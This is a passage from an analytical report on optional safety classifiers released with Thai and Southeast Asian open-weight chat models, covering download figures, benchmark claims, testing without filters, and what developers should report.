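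| Developer | Guard, downloads in a month | Chat model, downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| SCB 10X | Typhoon2-Safety: 100 | Typhoon 2, 8 billion parameters: 484 |
| AI Singapore | SEA-Guard, 12 billion parameters: 215 | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL: about 2,920 |

The guard and model figures come from different months. SCB 10X's guard figure is from late 2025, and its chat model's is from early 2026. AI Singapore's guard figure covers the guard's first month, in early 2026, and the SEA-LION figure is from August 2026. Even if the dates matched, a ratio of one to five would not mean that a fifth of users run the guard.

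Hugging Face counts every request for certain files as a download, including requests that only check whether a file exists, according to its *Models Download Stats*. An automated test that runs every night could therefore add 30 downloads a month. The count also leaves out copies that people get elsewhere, such as the 5,701 downloads of the same Typhoon 2 model that Ollama had recorded by June 2026.

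Download totals can differ greatly between sources. Google DeepMind reports 3.8 million downloads of Typhoon 2.1 within four months of its launch, or nearly a million a month. Typhoon 2.1 is newer and has a different upstream model, but greater popularity alone is unlikely to explain a figure about 2,000 times that of Typhoon 2.

Download counts also don't measure how many people each copy serves. *LionGuard 2*, a collection from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists 100 monthly downloads for one version of its guard and 32 for a newer one. Yet the Singapore government runs LionGuard in its own systems, where one copy can screen messages from many people. A guard with few downloads can therefore still be widely used. And a company that runs Typhoon may have chosen Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard instead of SCB 10X's guard.

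Hosted use is easier to guard and measure than use of downloaded copies. According to Google DeepMind, Typhoon 2.1 handles about a million requests a month through its online service. An operator can put one filter in front of all such requests and count how many it flags, but receives no record of the prompts people send to downloaded copies.

Developers could still get better evidence than they publish now. Hugging Face sells an add-on that gives publishers anonymised logs of individual requests for their models. If the logs use the same identifier for a user across repositories, SCB 10X or AI Singapore could count how many people who downloaded a chat model also downloaded the guard. They could also ask a sample of those people whether they run the guard. This would give a first estimate of what share of use is guarded, though people who want harmful output would be the least likely to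 reply.

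## What the release of an optional guard proves

Few figures show who runs a guard, so people may treat its publication as evidence of safety in itself. A bank that learns Typhoon 2 comes with a Thai safety classifier might conclude that the model is safe to put in front of customers. The release does show that SCB 10X knew a chat model could produce harmful text. It shows that software can detect such text in Thai only as far as the guard's test results do. It doesn't establish that the model is safe, that systems built on it are protected, or that the developer has met its responsibility. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

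| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the release provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knew of the risk | A statement or tool that addresses the risk | Yes |
| A guard can detect harm in the language | Recall and false positive rates on realistic local text | Only if good test results come with it |
| The model itself is safe | Attack success rate with no guard running | No |
| Systems built on the model are protected | Attack success rate with the guard, and evidence that the systems run it | No |
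| The developer has met its responsibility | An account of what the developer owes, and evidence that it has done it | No |

### Knowledge of the risk

A developer that builds a harm classifier expects harmful text. Pipatanakul and colleagues say they made a separate guard for Thai because some subjects are sensitive in Thailand but not in other countries. A developer that has listed gambling, coups and the monarchy as risky subjects can't easily argue later that it did not foresee harmful answers about them.

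A developer may publish a guard for general reasons, so doing so is not an admission that its model refuses badly. The Typhoon 2 team gives culture and language as its reasons for building the guard, and does not mention refusals lost in adaptation. The guard would make sense even if the model had lost none. Meta offers Llama Guard 3 to developers who use its own chat models, which it trained to refuse harmful requests.

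Written warnings can be better evidence of what a developer knew about a particular model. AI Singapore states that SEA-LION version 4.5 has not been aligned for safety, which is much more specific evidence than the existence of SEA-Guard. By contrast, SCB 10X warns that the 8-billion-parameter Typhoon 2 may give inaccurate, biased or objectionable answers, which is true of almost any chat model.

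### Detection in the local language

Tasawong and colleagues set three questions for a regional guard: whether it works equally well across languages, whether it can apply knowledge of local culture, and whether it handles kinds of material absent from its training data. For the first question, they paired every item in SEA-SafeguardBench with an English version, so a tester can compare a guard's verdicts on the same content in two languages.

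Typhoon2-Safety does well on the first question, with an average F1 of 77.5 in English and 76.1 in Thai. The evidence on local culture is thinner because Pipatanakul and colleagues give only one score for all 23 sensitive Thai subjects. Their training data table lists 1,732 examples about the monarchy but only 24 about environmental issues and land rights. A guard could do badly on the rarer subjects without much effect on the overall score.

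The team also concludes that Typhoon2-Safety achieves "superior performance across all benchmarks", but its own tables contradict this. In Thai, at least one rival scored higher on two of the six tests. In English, one rival, WildGuard, scored higher on five. Typhoon2-Safety has the better English average, by 77.5 to 76.5, only because of the test on Thai subjects, which came from the same process as its training data. Without that test, WildGuard leads by 81.0 to 75.2. The results support the narrower claim that a small guard can detect many kinds of harm in Thai better than older English-centred guards.

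Which test a developer chooses can even reverse the ranking. Sekine (2025), in slides from November of that year, compares general chat models with guards on two Japanese tests. These are the F1 scores on a scale of 100:

| Model | Type | AnswerCarefully | WildGuardTestJP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | General chat model | 81.2 | 61.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | General chat model | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| WildGuard | Guard | 49.9 | 79.8 |
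| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard | 63.8 | 90.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Guard | 75.5 | 87.5 |

Both chat models beat all three guards on AnswerCarefully, but Qwen3Guard has the best score on WildGuardTestJP. Sekine's team was still analysing why. One possible reason is that AnswerCarefully's guidelines count some factual errors and omissions as harmful, while developers train most guards to look for crime, violence and hate. A company that published only the WildGuardTestJP score of 90.1 would lead buyers to think Qwen3Guard catches nearly everything harmful in Japanese, although it does much worse under a broader definition of harm.

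### The model without its guard

A guard leaves the chat model's weights unchanged, so even a perfect guard is no evidence that the model itself refuses anything. To find out whether it does, a tester has to switch off every filter and send the model harmful prompts.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the company ran all safety tests on its current open-weight family "without safety filters", to evaluate what the models themselves do. Google presents this as its testing method and doesn't argue that every open model should be judged this way. But the method suits open weights, because a person who downloads the model gets exactly what Google tested.

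The published safety results are less useful to a national developer. Google DeepMind reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3 but gives no rates, although the same page lists mathematics, coding and science scores to a tenth of a percentage point. It also doesn't break the safety results down by language, though the model supports more than 35. A Thai team therefore can't take the official model's violation rate from these results when calculating how much a guard has to catch. They also stop applying once the team trains the model further.

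Meta says that Llama 3.1, like other large language models, is "not designed to be deployed in isolation" and should run in a system with additional guardrails. On this view, testing the model alone is unfair because nobody is supposed to deploy it that way.

It is reasonable to test the model either with its guard or without it. Tests with the guard estimate the risk to a bank's customers, and tests without it estimate the risk from the copies that students and fraudsters run at home. Publishing the weights creates the second risk whatever the developer recommends, so a claim that the model is safe has to rest on tests without the guard.

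AI Singapore has also claimed that its chat model, SEA-LION, is more resistant to harmful requests written in languages other than English because it is fluent in the region's languages. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships for AI products, made this argument to GovInsider, a publication about government technology. He said attackers often use other languages because companies do most of their safety training in English (Thian, *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*).

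This is plausible, since a model has to understand a request to recognise it as harmful. But fluency also helps a model give a better harmful answer, and adaptation brought no consistent benefit in the Thai comparison of upstream and adapted models. A few months after the interview, AI Singapore released version 4.5 with the warning that it had not aligned the model for safety. To support Pereira's claim, AI Singapore would have to run the same attacks on SEA-LION and its upstream model in each language with SEA-Guard off, because SEA-Guard's own scores don't measure SEA-LION's safety.

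### Systems built on the model

SCB 10X comes closest to claiming that the systems are protected. Its announcement, *Introducing 'Typhoon 2'* (2025), concludes that, with "enhanced safety features", the model can be applied effectively on all platforms. It recommends the model for customer service in consumer finance, medical data analysis and public information services. The guard is the only safety feature in the announcement's list of key features, and its alerts protect a bank's customers only if the bank's software or staff act on them.

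SCB 10X is more cautious on the guard's download page. It says the classifier is still in development and recommends that developers assess the risks in their own use. This caution fits the evidence better, because Pipatanakul and colleagues did not report how often Typhoon 2 gave harmful answers with the guard in place.

Pereira described SEA-Guard more modestly, as an additional layer of safety that developers can use. But if the chat model refuses few harmful requests, the guard has to catch most of them, and its misses matter much more.

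AI Singapore also advises human oversight of SEA-Guard and a second check before its output is treated as final. In practice, human reviewers can correct many of the guard's false alarms but few of its misses. Suppose a public chatbot receives 10,000 prompts a day and the guard flags 300. One or two people could review those, but the harmful prompts that the guard missed are among the other 9,700, and finding them would mean reading them all.

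Ricoh has the strongest claim that customers run its guard, because Ricoh includes it in its on-premises kit. Ricoh describes the protection as stronger and "multi-layered" now that the guard checks replies as well as prompts. But two filters based on the same guard can miss many of the same things, as happened with Meta's guard in Thai.

Ricoh tested its two checks on separate sets of items, so its figures don't measure how much the checks overlap. Measuring their combined protection would require running one set of conversations through both. Ricoh's announcement includes a comment from Meta's Japanese arm, which expects the technology to become a foundation for safe adoption of AI. Meta has an interest in the success of products built on Llama, and its Japanese arm doesn't report any tests of its own in the comment.

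### What upstream companies ask of other developers

Companies in the model supply chain mostly assign responsibility to the developers who come after them. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) makes product developers responsible for assessing the risks of their own use and describes Llama as part of a system that puts the developer "in the driver seat".

Under Meta's guide, developers may tune Llama 3.1 for languages outside its supported list, but they are then responsible for ensuring that any use in those languages is safe. Meta lists the supported languages as English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. The rule therefore covers a Japanese model such as Llama 3.1 Swallow, and would cover a Tamil or Bengali one, but it does not cover Typhoon 2's use of Thai.

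Taken literally, the rule requires more than any publisher of open weights can do. The Swallow team can't ensure that strangers use its model safely, and an optional guard wouldn't change that. A more workable reading is that the team has to do what it can before release: test refusals in Japanese, repair them where they are weak, and explain what weaknesses remain. A guard can help with the remaining risk, but publishing one doesn't complete any of these steps.

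Meta's support for Thai helps Thai developers less if they start from a base model, as SCB 10X mostly did, because they don't inherit Meta's safety tuning. Meta recommends tuning base models to make unsafe output less likely, but the Typhoon 2 paper lists no instruction data specifically for that purpose.

The guide also advises that output filters cover every language people use in the region a product serves. Typhoon2-Safety's training data is in Thai and English. A bank in southern Thailand, where many people speak Malay, would need to test the guard in Malay or add another one, such as SEA-Guard, which covers Thai and Malay.

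Google's position has changed with its licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibit a list of uses and let anyone who modifies a model add terms that don't conflict with Google's. A national developer could therefore require every public service built on its model to run a guard. Such a clause would give a bank a legal reason to keep the guard on, but a fraudster would ignore it.

In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced that the newer family would come under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that does not restrict how people use the software. Google now relies on advice instead, with Google DeepMind encouraging developers to add safeguards that fit their product and policies.

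Alibaba's rules concern what people do with Qwen. *Model Governance* prohibits using it for fraud, spreading misinformation or bypassing security safeguards, among other purposes. Using a Qwen-based model for fraud breaks these rules whether or not the model has a guard, but running one without a guard to ask about school history does not.

The local developers in turn pass responsibility on to the people who use their models. SCB 10X asks developers to assess the risks in their own setting. AI Singapore advises users of SEA-Guard to do their own safety tuning and take their own security measures, and disclaims liability for damage from the weights and code. The user may be a student with a laptop, who can't do any of this.

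There is a good argument for leaving some safety measures to whoever builds the final product. A bank knows that its chatbot should discuss loans and a hospital knows that its chatbot should discuss overdoses, but a model developer can't choose one filter setting that suits both. Meta makes this argument when it says the safety measures that depend most on context belong in the system around the model.

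The argument is much weaker for requests that almost every deployment should refuse, such as writing a message to steal bank passwords. The model developer can train that refusal once for every copy of the model, while each operator would have to install a filter separately. The developer also has the training data, the computing power and the earlier versions of the model, so it is best placed to find out how adaptation changed refusals.

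Under a fair division of responsibility, the developer would therefore test the weights without a guard, repair what it reasonably can and report the results, while the operator would choose, configure and run a guard. Publishing a guard helps the operator but doesn't relieve the developer of its own share. Publishing an optional tool also doesn't change a company's legal duties, and Meta tells developers to decide on safety practices in light of the jurisdiction where they deploy a product.

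### What a release would have to report

Four pieces of information would let outsiders judge the stronger claims.

1. How often the model gives harmful answers in the target language, with and without the guard. The figure without the guard is evidence about the model, and the difference between the two shows what the guard adds. The official chat model's rate on the same prompts would show whether the guard makes up for the adaptation.
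2. The exact version of the guard, and the threshold or mode used in the test.
3. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts in the language.
4. Whether the sample code, server command or product runs the guard by default.

Most of this would take developers little extra work. Meta already advises them to test their safeguards by scoring the model's responses to public sets of prompts, so a developer who follows this advice would only have to publish the results.

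The version matters because guards change. In May 2026, Ricoh released a free guard dated 20 May, but for test results it refers readers to its December 2025 announcement of a guard dated 30 November 2025. The two may behave almost identically, but a company that downloads the new one has no published score for it. Small changes are likely, since the F1 of Ricoh's guard on prompts rose from 0.893 to 0.909 between June and November 2025.

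The choice of mode can affect a guard's score more than the choice of version. For its average scores, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses whichever of the guard's two modes did better on each test. On the two English tests mentioned earlier, Aegis and OpenAI's moderation set, the average F1 is 86.4 when calculated this way, 80.1 in strict mode alone and 78.7 in loose mode alone. A developer has to choose one mode before users arrive and can't switch to the better one for each prompt, so the guard wouldn't reach the 86.4 average in use.

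An F1 score doesn't determine the false positive rate either. Typhoon2-Safety scored 88.5 on Thai subjects, and the score for random guessing implies that about half of the test items were harmful. With that mix, a guard could score 88.5 by catching every harmful item and wrongly flagging 26% of the harmless ones, which would often annoy a bank's customers. It could also score 88.5 by catching 79% of the harmful items and wrongly flagging none.

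A sufficient report could be as short as this example, which uses invented figures: "On 2,000 harmful Thai prompts, the official chat model gave harmful answers to 10%. Our model gave harmful answers to 25% without the guard and 6% with version 1.2 of the guard at a threshold of 0.5. The guard blocked 2% of 5,000 ordinary prompts. Our server command starts the guard unless the user turns it off." A reader could see that the guard makes up for the lost refusals where it runs, and that copies without it are 2.5 times as likely as the official model to give a harmful answer.

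SCB 10X's release of Typhoon 2 supplies little of this:

| Information | What the Typhoon 2 release provides |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers in Thai without the guard | None. ThaiSafetyBench later tested the models |
| Harmful answers in Thai with the guard | None |
| Version of the guard | A single version, labelled "preview" |
| Threshold | No recommendation. The sample code picks the likelier of two labels, which amounts to 0.5 |
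| False positive rate in Thai | None. The published scores are all F1 |
| Default setup | The chat model's sample code and server command run no guard |

The guard's sample code doesn't show how to combine a reply with the prompt that led to it. Pipatanakul and colleagues designed the guard for both prompts and replies, but the code from SCB 10X classifies four separate texts, each the length of a user's question. Developers who combine prompts and replies differently could get different results from the same guard at the same threshold.

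Typhoon 2 supports the claims that SCB 10X knew of the risk and that its guard detects a good deal of harmful Thai text. A bank could not tell from the release whether the model refuses reliably, how much the guard would reduce harmful answers, or how many customers it would wrongly block.

SCB 10X could fill most of the gaps without training anything, by testing Typhoon 2 with and without the guard, as outlined earlier, and adding the guard to the chat model's sample code. Typhoon 2.5 would need its own test even with the same guard, because it is built on a different upstream model.
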